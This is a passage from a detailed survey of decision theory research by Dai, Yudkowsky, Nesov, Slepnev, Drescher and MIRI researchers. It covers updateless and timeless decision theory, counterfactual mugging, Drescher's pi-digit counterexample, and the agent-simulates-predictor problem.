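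Asking what "original preferences over possible worlds" includes makes the objection more precise. Let *p* be the agent's original probability for heads. With Nesov's stakes, paying is better when 10,000*p* > 100(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 1 per cent. For a fair coin, *p* is one half. But Omega could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, paying out if the digit is even and asking for $100 if it is odd. An agent that could not calculate the digit would give each case a probability of one half, and so would want to be an agent that pays. An agent that knew from the start that the digit is odd would give even a probability of zero and refuse. The instruction not to update does not determine which starting point is right, so it has to come with a list of the facts, including mathematical facts, that the agent may take for granted.

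### Later views

MIRI's researchers eventually accepted Nesov's criticism. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) records a conversation between several of them and two staff members of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In its terminology notes, MIRI's Rob Bensinger describes TDT as "superseded" because a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. TDT's successor was functional decision theory (FDT), a name that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017 for approaches similar to UDT. Abram Demski of MIRI said that a version of FDT with updating put back in "is basically TDT".

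Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case that would distinguish an agent that evaluates whole policies but still updates from one that does not update at all. Demski gave counterfactual mugging, where "pay on tails" is a bad policy for an agent that has already ruled out heads. Dai's move from single outputs to policies in UDT1.1 therefore did not by itself settle whether to update.

The researchers agreed less about updatelessness than about the failure of TDT. Scott Garrabrant said the consensus at MIRI and on LessWrong favoured it. Demski considered it a live debate. He asked which prior a UDT agent should use and how much information should go into it, and doubted whether realistic agents had a prior at all, rather than a series of partly coherent states of belief. He thought it reasonable to believe that "updatelessness is doomed", and had at times believed it himself. Someone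 who held this view would still want an agent that paid Omega, but would need another way to get one.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) takes up the problem of someone who was not born an updateless agent and wants "non-tautological grounds" for behaving like one. It considers four:

1. **Commitment.** An agent can resolve now to act as it would have wanted to commit itself. This covers future muggings, but not one that the agent is already in when it makes the resolution.
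2. **Caring about other worlds.** The agent may value what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it thinks that world exists.
3. **Uncertainty about being simulated.** This is the reason that Armstrong noticed.
4. **Rejecting the alternatives.** Every theory that updates has to rely on some account of anthropic reasoning, and these accounts have odd implications and can lead an agent into a series of bets that is sure to lose.

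The essay puts most weight on the fourth reason. It also finds that the reasons lead to different behaviour, so two people who call themselves updateless may disagree about what to do. Even the first three together probably would not persuade an agent to pay when Omega's "coin" is a mathematical fact that the agent has always known.

Dai's confidence had fallen by then. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he was "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track. The first problem on his list was indexical values, which are preferences that refer to oneself, such as wanting money for *me*. Suppose someone with selfish values is about to be copied. Beforehand, she wants good outcomes for both of the people who will wake up, but once they wake, each wants the money for herself. She would therefore change her future values if she could, which means her values are not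 reflectively consistent. UDT avoids the problem only because its utility function takes the histories of whole worlds as input, and nothing in such a history marks which copy is "me". Human beings seem to have indexical values, though, and UDT cannot represent the reason that someone who cares only about the branch she is in has for keeping the $100.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that these conflicts were like those of a person who plans to get up early and then turns off the alarm. She considered them a real feature of human psychology, but thought a rational agent should settle them by a kind of negotiation between its copies. She also thought later work supported the idea that UDT was "morally" correct, meaning that its intuition and many of its recommendations were sound even though no existing formal version was. Dai was not persuaded and still considered most of the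 problems wide open.

Two lines of work bear on the remaining dispute. The first tries to prove consistency in theorems instead of having it hold "by definition". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time. Earlier researchers had tried this with agents that must prove their actions are acceptable, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. Results like these can establish the conditions under which an updateless agent would stay updateless, but they don't give an agent that updates a reason to pay once it has seen tails.

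Demski has also tried to supply such a reason. He rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that there is no real conflict because CDT and EDT evaluate actions while UDT evaluates policies. He argues that one should test a decision procedure by how well it does on average in a problem, provided that the beliefs it receives are accurate. The result depends on how strictly one applies this condition. If Omega may ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs, UDT is the best procedure. If the agent's beliefs must be accurate even inside Omega's hypothetical question, the agent has to know that it may be hypothetical, and an agent that updates can then also reach the right answer. Demski prefers the looser condition because it covers more problems, but he admits that the problem then does not supply a prior, so the UDT agent has to bring its own.

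He also leaves room for an agent to refuse. An agent may be unsure what it ought to care about, and it may count how the coin landed as part of that question, because it wants good outcomes in the real world rather than in some other one. Such an agent can turn Omega down without working against itself. Demski has not yet worked out the details of this proposal.

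## How an agent works out what depends on its choice

In all the group's theories, whether or not the agent updates, it chooses as if it were fixing the output of a computation. It therefore has to work out what else would be different if that output were different. Yudkowsky used causal graphs for this, Dai used probabilities, and Nesov and Slepnev used proofs.

Their methods are easiest to compare when the Predictor in Newcomb's problem does not run the player's program. Suppose somebody else wrote the Predictor's program in another language but, like Nesov's `agent2()`, it always gives the same answer as the player's.

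### Three methods for one Predictor

In Yudkowsky's causal graph, arrows run from the node for the agent's output to both the player's choice and the Predictor's forecast, so setting the node to "one box" fills box B. Setting the node also cuts it off from whatever determines it. This operation, called surgery, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His theory of causation does not cover uncertainty about logic.

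*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* uses an example about two calculators to answer a possible objection, that Yudkowsky assumes the answer he wants by drawing an arrow to the Predictor. Both calculators are set to multiply 123 by 456, and one goes to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone who has inspected every part of both machines, but has not done the multiplication, knows that the displays will match but not what they will show. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, two events must be independent once all their common causes are known, unless one causes the other. Keeping those rules requires adding a common cause that the inspector has not observed, the result of 123 × 456. When the inspector sees the Venus calculator show 56,088, they learn the result, and therefore what the Mars calculator will show.

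Describing ordinary beliefs therefore requires such nodes, even when nobody is making a decision. But the argument does not show how an agent would discover that two differently written programs belong under the same node. Yudkowsky acknowledged that learning an unknown causal graph was already extremely difficult for a machine and logical uncertainty made it harder.

After reading *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai commented that Yudkowsky seemed to have specified a "causal" timeless decision theory, whereas Dai's own was "evidential". Dai's agent provisionally assumes that its program S is equivalent to some strategy, then recalculates its probabilities for everything it is unsure about, including the output of the Predictor's program. It can do this without being certain that the Predictor's program matches S. If it is 95 per cent confident that the two outputs will agree,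 whichever answer S gives, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has an expected value of $51,000. The theory has no rule for arriving at the 95 per cent.

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov and Slepnev's agent needs no graph or probability if it can prove that the two programs always agree. But if every such proof is too long for its search to find, it cannot prove a theorem about the payoffs, and being 95 per cent confident that the programs agree does not help it.

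Dai thought his approach was simpler and asked what advantage the causal one had. Part of the answer was Drescher's example of crossing a street. Careful pedestrians cross only when the road is clear, so one of them crossing is good evidence that it is clear. But a pedestrian who reasoned "suppose I cross; then the road must be clear" might walk into traffic. Surgery blocks this inference because it cuts the decision off from its causes. One reply to Dai also suggested that refusing to update might remove the difference between the two approaches, but its writer was not sure that this worked.

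### Metacircular decision theory

Drescher had run into the same problem when he proposed metacircular decision theory in August 2009. He started with an agent that knows some facts, draws inferences from them, and takes the action that implies the facts it most prefers. If the agent may use everything it knows, it can contradict itself. Suppose it has seven actions, A1 to A7, with A1 worth 1, A2 worth 2, and so on. It correctly values A7 at 7 and then considers A6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picks A6, A6 must be worth at least 7, even though A6 is worth 6.

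The agent therefore has to ignore some facts when it considers an action hypothetically. Drescher proposed that the agent itself choose which facts to ignore. It would look for the set that led to the best outcome when it evaluated its actions without those facts, and repeat the process until the set stopped changing. He regarded this procedure as the decision theory itself, rather than a test for one.

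Yudkowsky replied that surgery already avoids the A6 mistake, because the agent draws no conclusions about why it would have picked A6. He also argued that Drescher's agent must start with a decision theory to judge which set of facts leads to the best outcome. If it starts the procedure at 7 a.m. using CDT, it will judge that changing how it reasons can affect only what happens after 7 a.m. It would then adopt TDT for predictors that examine it later, keep CDT for any that examined it earlier, and see no reason to change again. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had probably found a test of reflective consistency, but said he might have misunderstood.

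Drescher largely agreed. He called his proposal "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct", and thought TDT more promising than any other theory he knew, including his own. He did suggest a different framing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between him and Yudkowsky, both might run the same decision process at some level of abstraction, but that abstract process has no preference for Drescher's points over Yudkowsky's. Drescher therefore did not want to identify with it, and preferred to reason as a particular person, thinking "if I cooperate, so will he".

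Dai asked in the same discussion why anyone needed causal graphs. His agent would simply work out that the world program returns 6 if S outputs A6. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty was hidden in Dai's "mathematical intuition". Someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did. But on the usual view of what happened, if Oswald had not shot him, nobody would have. Yudkowsky wanted a formal rule that would let an agent draw the second kind of conclusion about its own actions, and Pearl's theory supplied one.

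Dai later read some of Pearl's work and was still not convinced. He thought that assuming A6 to be the best action could even be useful while the agent was considering that action. If a very similar agent was about to face the same choice, the first agent could use the assumption to correctly predict that the other would also pick A6. The assumption would do no harm as long as the agent dropped it before comparing utilities.

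### Drescher's counterexample

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's rule for setting up the graph was that the agent treats its choice as determining the output of its decision computation, C, and of every other computation that depends on C. Drescher asked what "depends on" meant. Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on C if supposing different outputs for C lets the agent infer something new about that computation's output. In the clearest case, each possible output of C determines the other computation's output exactly.

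Drescher showed in February 2010 that this definition leads to a wrong decision. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* adapts a puzzle from his book in which both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In the original puzzle, the predictor simulates a player who sees $1,000,000 in the large box, and really puts the money there only if the simulated player takes just that box. Drescher added a computation that checks whether some digit of pi is zero. The digit is so far along that the player cannot calculate it and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being zero. The predictor now fills the large box if exactly one of these two statements is true:

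- **D:** the player takes only the large box on seeing the million.
- **E:** the digit is zero.

The player sees the million and so knows that exactly one statement is true. If the player takes one box, D is true and the digit is not zero. If the player takes both, D is false and the digit is zero. Each choice fixes the output of the pi computation, so by Yudkowsky's definition that computation depends on C. A TDT agent that badly wants the digit to be zero will therefore take both boxes.

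Nobody can choose a digit of pi, and trying to is expensive. The table assumes that the small box holds $1,000 and that a player who finds the large box empty takes both:

| Choice on seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The digit is zero for one player in ten whichever choice they make, so caring about it adds the same amount to both rows.

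One commenter accepted taking one box in the original puzzle, where players who would take both never see the million. In Drescher's version, a few such players do see it, and the digit is zero for all of them. The commenter asked why someone who already sees the million should not choose to be one of them. Drescher answered that if the player were going to take both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty, even though the player can see that it is full. His counterexample, like the original puzzle, therefore persuades only people willing to reason about a full box as if it might have been empty.

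### The replies to Drescher

Yudkowsky accepted that the example exposed an unfinished part of his theory and saw two ways to repair it. The first was to draw a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. He preferred the second, which was to separate what an agent learns by reasoning from what it learns by observation. The player has to look at a box to learn that exactly one of D and E is true, so the graph should have arrows from both D and E to the box. Changing C then changes D and the contents of the box, but not the digit of pi.

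Drescher doubted that a graph of mathematics made sense. He argued that if an agent could tell what would follow from a different mathematical fact, it could ask what would follow from C returning "one box", and would not need TDT's causal graph. Dai commented that this was basically what he had done in UDT1. When he reread the discussion later, he still could not see why TDT needed the graph.

Drescher also questioned the distinction between reasoning and observation. Someone who runs a theorem-proving program and reads the result on a screen has learned a mathematical fact by observation. The predictor could also tell a player whose eyes are closed that the laws and initial state of the universe imply the box contains $1,000,000. This implication is a mathematical fact, and the player could use it to make the same bad inference about pi.

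Yudkowsky then suggested that C controls something only if the link between them does not come from somebody having already computed C. He admitted that this looked "a bit ad-hoc", but thought it also gave the right answer in another case, where Omega truthfully tells a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the player and Agent X will make the same move. If Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, which Omega has compared with a simulation of the player, the player should defect, because cooperating would not change what is on the paper. If the player had instead compared two programs and proved that they agree, without knowing what either returns, it should cooperate. One commenter argued that the player should cooperate even when Agent X is a piece of paper, because Omega's statement leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

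Another reader proposed a simpler repair: the agent should never use a physical observation to infer one mathematical fact from another. A reply described a game in which this ban discards useful information. A hidden computation gives a number E, which is 0, 1 or 2, and the player picks a number C from the same three. The player wins 1, 10 or 100 points if E + C leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, when divided by 3. A display shows the remainder when E − D is divided by 3, where D is a perfect prediction of C. If the display shows 0, E must equal C, so picking 1 wins 100 points. In general, the player can always win 100 points by picking the number one higher than the display shows, counting 3 as 0. A player who may not use the display to learn about E can only guess, and wins 37 points on average.

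UDT1 handles Drescher's counterexample without any such rule. Dai's agent ignores its input while it works out what depends on its output, so it does not assume that the box is full, and without that assumption its choice carries no information about the digit. The agent compares the two rows of the table and takes one box, even if it values a zero digit at a billion dollars.

Drescher found this elegant, but he suspected that Dai had settled the question by how he wrote the world program. In Dai's program, the predictor and the player both use S. Someone could also write the original transparent-box puzzle as a program in which the predictor uses a fixed function S1 that happens to be identical to S. Both programs pay the same amount for whatever S actually returns, but in the second, supposing a different output for S leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes, as it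 would under CDT. Drescher wanted a principle that ruled this out.

Dai answered that a real AI would consider every possible world program and use its memories and observations to work out which ones it was in. Another reader thought the world program was part of the problem's description. Drescher replied that the description should supply only the physical set-up, because the decision theory's main job is to work out what would follow from each choice.

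Nesov's work later that year partly provides the principle Drescher wanted. If an agent can prove that S1 and S always agree, it makes the same choice with either program. But proof search does not help in the counterexample with the digit of pi. Every payoff there depends on that digit, which an agent with a limit on proof length cannot determine, so the agent finds no theorem about the payoff of either choice.

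### Dai and the functional decision theory paper

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a blackmail case with the same structure as Drescher's counterexample. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the AI would respond to a demand for $100 million. The researcher sends the demand only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse, and explains all this to the AI in the demand.

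An AI that follows EDT pays, because once it has received the demand, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An AI that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, and loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. An agent that does not update on the demand compares these averages and refuses, even if it uses conditional probabilities as Dai proposed.

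This fits the suggestion from 2009 that the two approaches might be equivalent without updating. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant used the same blackmail case to separate CDT from EDT easily when agents update. He said "you need to cheat" to separate them when agents do not update, by giving the agent an unusual way of forming beliefs. But he added that all real agents form beliefs in such ways, so it remains an open question whether the two differ without updating.

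Soares, quoted in the same exchange, believed this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author of the 2017 paper on functional decision theory. Speaking from memory and not wanting to put words in Dai's mouth, he said that Dai did not endorse the paper's focus on reasoning with causal graphs and was holding out for an account based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. Soares said he had tried to make the formal definition general enough to allow Dai's approach, but that the paper's emphasis was elsewhere. Bensinger added that a version based on counterfactuals had seemed easier to explain to philosophers.

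### Why no general method was found

By 2015 MIRI's researchers had tried to make both the graph-based and the proof-based methods precise, and neither was satisfactory. Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent using a graph would recognise its own algorithm if an opponent had disguised it or written it in a different programming language. The agent would also have to account for algorithms that only partly match its own, such as an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, or one that bases its moves on a rough model of the agent. The graph would have to show how changing the agent's output affects each of these algorithms, and nobody had a general rule for that. An agent with such a rule could apply it directly to the program that describes its environment and would not need the graph, much as Drescher had argued in 2010.

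With proof search, the agent doesn't need to find the copies, but it can compare only actions whose results it can prove, which is a serious limit when the environment is random. It can also misjudge another program's options, as it did with the agent that always chooses "Low".

Conditioning on the agent's output allows for uncertainty, but it is undefined for actions with probability zero, which is why Fallenstein had kept a version of the chicken rule. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour does not fully solve this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that almost always takes a bad action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. Conditioning on the best action includes this expense and so makes the action look worse than it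 is, even though the action would not have caused the damage.

All three methods need an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. People seem able to reason this way. Mathematicians showed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. This was far more informative than "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", but both implications are valid, and formal logic does not capture the difference. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could sensibly describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, even after a proof that it does not.

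Later work on logical uncertainty supplied part of what Dai's approach needed. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski mentioned logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. They have some guarantees of rationality, and a large but finite computer could run one. In 2021, Demski still counted the choice between counterfactuals and conditional probabilities among the "live debates". Garrabrant was partly inclined to think that conditioning without updating was right for an ideal reasoner, but he warned that an agent that wrongly treated itself as ideal could make catastrophic mistakes. He hoped that better ways of describing agents would "make this question go away".

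## Predictors and opponents that reason about the agent

In Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the other party responds only to what the agent chooses. All the group's theories had trouble when the other party could also respond to how the agent reached its choice. Dai came up with two examples in 2009, and Drescher later turned one into a version of Newcomb's problem that the group never fully solved.

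### A game between submitted programs

Dai described the first game in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega has two programs that run TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. A player submits a third program, and Omega gives that program's source code to the other two. Two of the three programs then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

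Suppose the player submits a CDT program, which is certain to defect. Each of Omega's programs is equally likely to meet this program or the other TDT program, which will make the same move as it does:

| Move by Omega's program | Against the other TDT program | Against the CDT program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 by defecting against whichever one it meets. If the player submits a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and the TDT program gets 5. Both theories therefore recommend submitting a CDT program. Omega's programs read the submitted code, so the choice of program affects them causally.

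Dai then supposed that a TDT agent had to play in person and could rewrite itself beforehand. If the stakes were high enough, it would turn itself into an agent that defects. Yudkowsky had argued that TDT was reflectively consistent on problems where the agent's algorithm affects the payoff only through its decision. Dai asked whether his game was a counterexample or fell outside that class of problems.

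Yudkowsky answered that Dai's game fell outside the problems he had designed TDT for, in which Omega's behaviour depends directly on the agent's decision. In Dai's game, Omega's programs respond to how the submitted program's move depends on theirs, so a program that always defects faces different payoffs from one whose move matches theirs.

He also suggested that Omega's programs might resolve to defect whenever a player submits a CDT program. The player would then get 1 point from a CDT program and 5 from a TDT program. But carrying out this threat would lower the average payoff to each of Omega's programs from 2.5 to 1, so the threat helps them only if it changes what the player submits. It was unclear which side should count as committing first, and Yudkowsky called this another open problem.

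He thought that anything that would make a TDT agent rewrite itself in order to defect should make it defect without rewriting itself. Dai replied that the rewriting was camouflage, since it makes the agent look the same as one that followed CDT from the start. Nesov doubted this would work if many agents tried it, because others would begin to suspect that a CDT program was the result of such a rewrite.

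Yudkowsky compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D", for "defect", written on it. With Dai's payoffs, TDT agents keep cooperating as long as more than one opponent in five is a TDT agent, so some opponents that always defect can profit from them without being rational. But somebody who writes "D" on the cardboard because they expect TDT agents to cooperate is already reasoning about how those agents will respond, and Yudkowsky questioned whether such a person had really moved first.

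Dai was more concerned with people who do not yet follow TDT and might have a reason not to start. More than a decade later, he restated the game as a story about evolution. One member of a population of TDT agents mutates into a CDT agent, and everyone knows this has happened but not to whom. When two members meet at random, the TDT agents still cooperate, and the mutant exploits them. The mutant should never become a TDT agent or let a TDT program decide for it. Dai asked how people could know that they were not in the mutant's position, though he did not conclude that TDT was wrong.

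Yudkowsky had seen a related danger in 2009. An agent whose choice is correlated with few others loses less by defecting, because fewer opponents will defect along with it. An agent cannot deliberately leave a large correlated group, since the other members would try to leave too, but it could join one by accident. He thought people building an AI should avoid giving it a decision procedure that correlates its choices with those of more agents than necessary.

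### Agent simulates predictor

Dai's other example from 2009 is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has far more computing power. The stronger agent may simulate the weaker one while working out the consequences of its own options, and so learn the weaker agent's move. That move then no longer seems to depend on the stronger agent's choice, so the stronger agent defects. The weaker agent can foresee this, so it defects too.

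Nesov asked why the stronger agent would provoke mutual defection. Dai answered that it has no choice. UDT treats the "mathematical intuition" as a black box, so if the black box finds its answers by simulating the opponent, the agent cannot stop it. A general ban on simulation would also be wrong, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors an agent should simulate its opponent if it can.

The same weakness costs an agent money when it bargains. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game, taken from Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human reasons that the agent will learn any number they write and then choose its best reply,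 so they write 9 and the agent gets 1. Slepnev called this "the stupid winner paradox", because two superintelligent players could presumably agree on 5 each. Soares and Fallenstein credited the game to Slepnev, but Dai believed he had thought of it first.

Drescher distilled such games into a one-player problem called "agent simulates predictor", which he put to the workshop list in April 2010. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011. The set-up is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms:

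1. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor and learn the prediction.
2. It will then treat the contents of box B as fixed.
3. Taking both boxes will look $1,000 better whatever box B contains, so the agent will take both.

The predictor therefore leaves box B empty. The agent simulates the predictor, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes as predicted, and gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

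A reader asked why a UDT agent would not take one box even after learning that the box was empty, since it pays in counterfactual mugging even when it knows that it has lost the coin toss. Slepnev replied that the agent in his versions of UDT has to prove that taking one box leads the predictor to expect one box. It fails to find such a proof because it doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing time. Dai later explained more generally that a UDT1.1 agent does not update on its observations but does update on the mathematical facts it works out, including the result of a simulation. The obvious remedy was to stop it from updating on those facts too, but nobody knew how to do this without causing other problems.

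### The problem in terms of proofs

In Slepnev's formal version, the agent searches all proofs up to some length and takes the action with the best proved payoff, as his 2010 agent did. The predictor also searches for proofs, but only up to a much shorter length. Its one advantage is an extra axiom stating that the agent's formal system is consistent.

Let X be the amount in box B. The agent can trace the predictor's whole run, so it will prove that taking one box leads to X and that taking both leads to X + $1,000. It would take one box only if it also proved that doing so leads to at least X + $1,000. But then its formal system would have proved two different payoffs for the action it takes, which is a contradiction. The predictor's extra axiom rules this out, so the predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes. The proof is short because the predictor does not trace the agent's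 run.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two cases in which one party searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, however long, and the other searches proofs in standard set theory up to a length limit. Set theory has stronger axioms and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

When the agent uses set theory, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. It always stops running, so Peano arithmetic can trace its run and prove what it does. Set theory therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. This lets the agent prove that taking one box leads to a full box.

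When the agent and the predictor swap formal systems, the agent gets $1,000. The predictor can now show, with a short proof in set theory, that its prediction will be provable in Peano arithmetic, whichever prediction it makes. In either case the agent will use that theorem and take both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty.

A commenter thought that the second agent might be right to take both boxes, because its formal system cannot prove that the predictor's formal system is consistent. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box leads to nothing but finds no proof that it leads to $1,000,000. Proving both or neither would at least have been a sign that something was wrong.

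### Objections to the problem

Several readers thought that Drescher's problem was badly posed. One saw a contradiction in assuming both that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and that the simulated predictor behaves the same whatever the agent does. Slepnev answered that the predictor does predict correctly. Another reader pointed out that Slepnev had not said what happens if the predictor finds no proof. Slepnev suggested that it should leave box B empty, which does not change the result because the predictor does find a proof.

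A third reader thought the predictor's extra axiom gave it an unfair advantage. The agent could not have a matching axiom, because two formal systems that each assume the other's consistency are both inconsistent. Slepnev was impatient with arguments about assumptions. He had taken a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept rejecting its premises, and he thought people made progress by working out what followed from a problem's premises.

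Nesov thought the problem revealed no fault in UDT. He argued that a predictor whose forecast does not depend on the agent's decision is like a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and nobody can get more than $1,000 from that rock. Other agents may do better, but only because the problem gives them a different rock. Drescher replied that the forecast is independent only in UDT's sense of "dependence", and he was questioning whether that sense was right. Slepnev sided with Drescher, arguing that a human like himself could win in this situation and a UDT agent could not. Dai later answered that the predictor, unlike a rock, makes its forecast by reasoning about how the agent reasons. Somebody deciding which agent to build has no reason to ignore this, because the predictor will respond to what they build.

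Another objection was that a world should be a function from strategies to outcomes, where a strategy specifies a decision for each observation. A predictor may then respond to the agent's strategy, but not to the decision theory that produced it. Nesov had made a similar demand on the workshop list in April 2010, and Dai had replied with two more versions of Newcomb's problem, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. They count computing time in ticks, or single steps:

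- **A deadline.** Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 ticks and predicts one box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has 10^200 free ticks in which to decide.
- **A million boxes.** Omega spends 10^100 ticks predicting which box the agent will choose, using any shortcuts it can find, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 ticks, but no copy of the predictor's code.

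The agent needs to be predictable in the first version and unpredictable in the second. How it reaches its decision affects the payoff as much as the decision itself, so a list of its outputs is not enough to determine the payoff.

### UDT2

Dai sent his proposed solution, UDT2, to the workshop list on 25 January 2011. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma between a weak agent, A, and a strong agent, B. He thought A should turn itself into a program, K, instead of choosing a move directly. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit.

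If B simulates A, it now discovers that A has become K. B can easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B therefore has a reason to become K, and both agents cooperate. Simulating A no longer disconnects B's choice from the result, because K's move still depends on what B does.

An agent under UDT2 chooses which program to become and how long to think first, rather than choosing an output or a policy. Dai suggested running the mathematical intuition and interrupting it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent considers what would follow if its program S, having received input X, became program T at that moment. It compares the expected utilities of all such programs and returns the best one's output for X. One of the options is to keep thinking until the next interruption.

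Dai thought UDT2 could also solve the copying game that UDT1 had failed to solve, in which two numbered copies have to choose different options. Each copy would become the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B", as long as the copies' choices of program were correlated according to the mathematical intuition. UDT1.1 reaches the same result only because the agent has a built-in instruction to set its input aside. Dai hoped doing without this instruction would make UDT2 a better starting point for studying bargaining.

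He also believed that UDT2 solved Drescher's problem and both of his own Newcomb variants, but he left out the details. The proposal still relied on an unspecified mathematical intuition, so nobody could check these claims by proof, as Slepnev had done for his agents. When Dai reposted the message years later, he wrote that he was not very happy with UDT2. In January 2019 he still thought that it did better than UDT1.1 on Drescher's problem, but found it less elegant than he had hoped, according to a comment in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a “fair” problem?*

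### The limited predictor problem

Nesov suggested another approach, in which the agent would choose not to simulate the predictor. It would decide quickly, using a small part of its computing time, so that the predictor could work out what the agent would do. Slepnev liked the idea but did not know how to formalise it in general. In March 2012 he published results on a simpler case, the limited predictor problem, and gave Dai much of the credit.

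The predictor in this problem simulates the agent for N steps rather than searching for proofs. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor assumes that it will take both boxes, so the agent has to choose one box within N steps. This is close to Dai's version with a deadline.

Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle solves the problem if N is large enough. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's running time is short and has a provable upper limit. If N is above that limit, the formal system can prove that the predictor's simulation will finish and give the right answer, so the agent takes one box.

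Without an oracle, the agent has to search for the proof itself, and this can take too long. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for N steps, where N is a random 100-digit number with no shorter description. The predictor's source code has to contain N, which takes about 330 bits. Any proof about the world has to quote that code, so it is at least as long. There are roughly 10^100 strings of 330 bits, so an agent that checks every possible proof, shortest first, will usually need more than N steps to reach the right one. By then the predictor has stopped its simulation and left box B empty.

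The agent can succeed if N is very large but has a short definition, such as 10^(10^(10^10)). Slepnev designed an agent that can calculate an upper limit on its own running time from the length of the proofs it has searched. This limit grows double exponentially with the length of the proof the agent needs, and the agent takes one box whenever N is above the limit.

Slepnev's agent extends Nesov's idea of control from a program's output to its running time. A program that can reason about how long it runs can make true whatever follows from finishing early, and Slepnev thought the same could work for memory use and other properties. His agent handles problems in which the payoff depends only on the output and the running time, as long as giving the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff. Slepnev had no comparable solution to Drescher's original problem, in which the predictor reasons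 about the agent instead of running it.

### Fair and unfair problems

In 2010, Slepnev called a problem "fair" if its result depends only on what the agent returns. The group's work with halting oracles gave the distinction between fair and unfair problems a more practical meaning. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he and Nesov discussed whether to write up their results. The group had a satisfactory account of fair problems, in which the agent can easily prove what each action leads to, but no good account of "even slightly 'unfair' problems", such as Drescher's problem or a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players have different payoffs.

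Three classes of problem later met Slepnev's standard of fairness: one-player games with a fixed tree of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He considered the three basically equivalent. He could not define such a class for programs without an oracle. Drescher's problem did not fit any of the three, and Slepnev thought it did not seem fair in spirit either.

Dai saw little use in a definition that excluded Drescher's problem. He considered a problem fair if it captured some part of a real one, and Drescher's captured part of bargaining. Another participant in the 2019 discussion suspected that any theory that did well on such problems would do badly on others. Dai answered that one could combine two theories by working out which kind of problem the agent faces and applying the theory that suits it. But a predictor that reasons about the agent will examine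 the combined theory, and may respond differently than it would to an agent that had only the suitable theory.

Another reply in that discussion made the problem look fair by repeating it many times. Suppose the predictor has enough computing time to review all earlier rounds and learns from them what the agent tends to do. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will eventually predict one box, whatever the agent's source code. The payoff then depends only on the agent's policy. This doesn't help an agent that faces the problem only once, because the predictor has no record to learn from.

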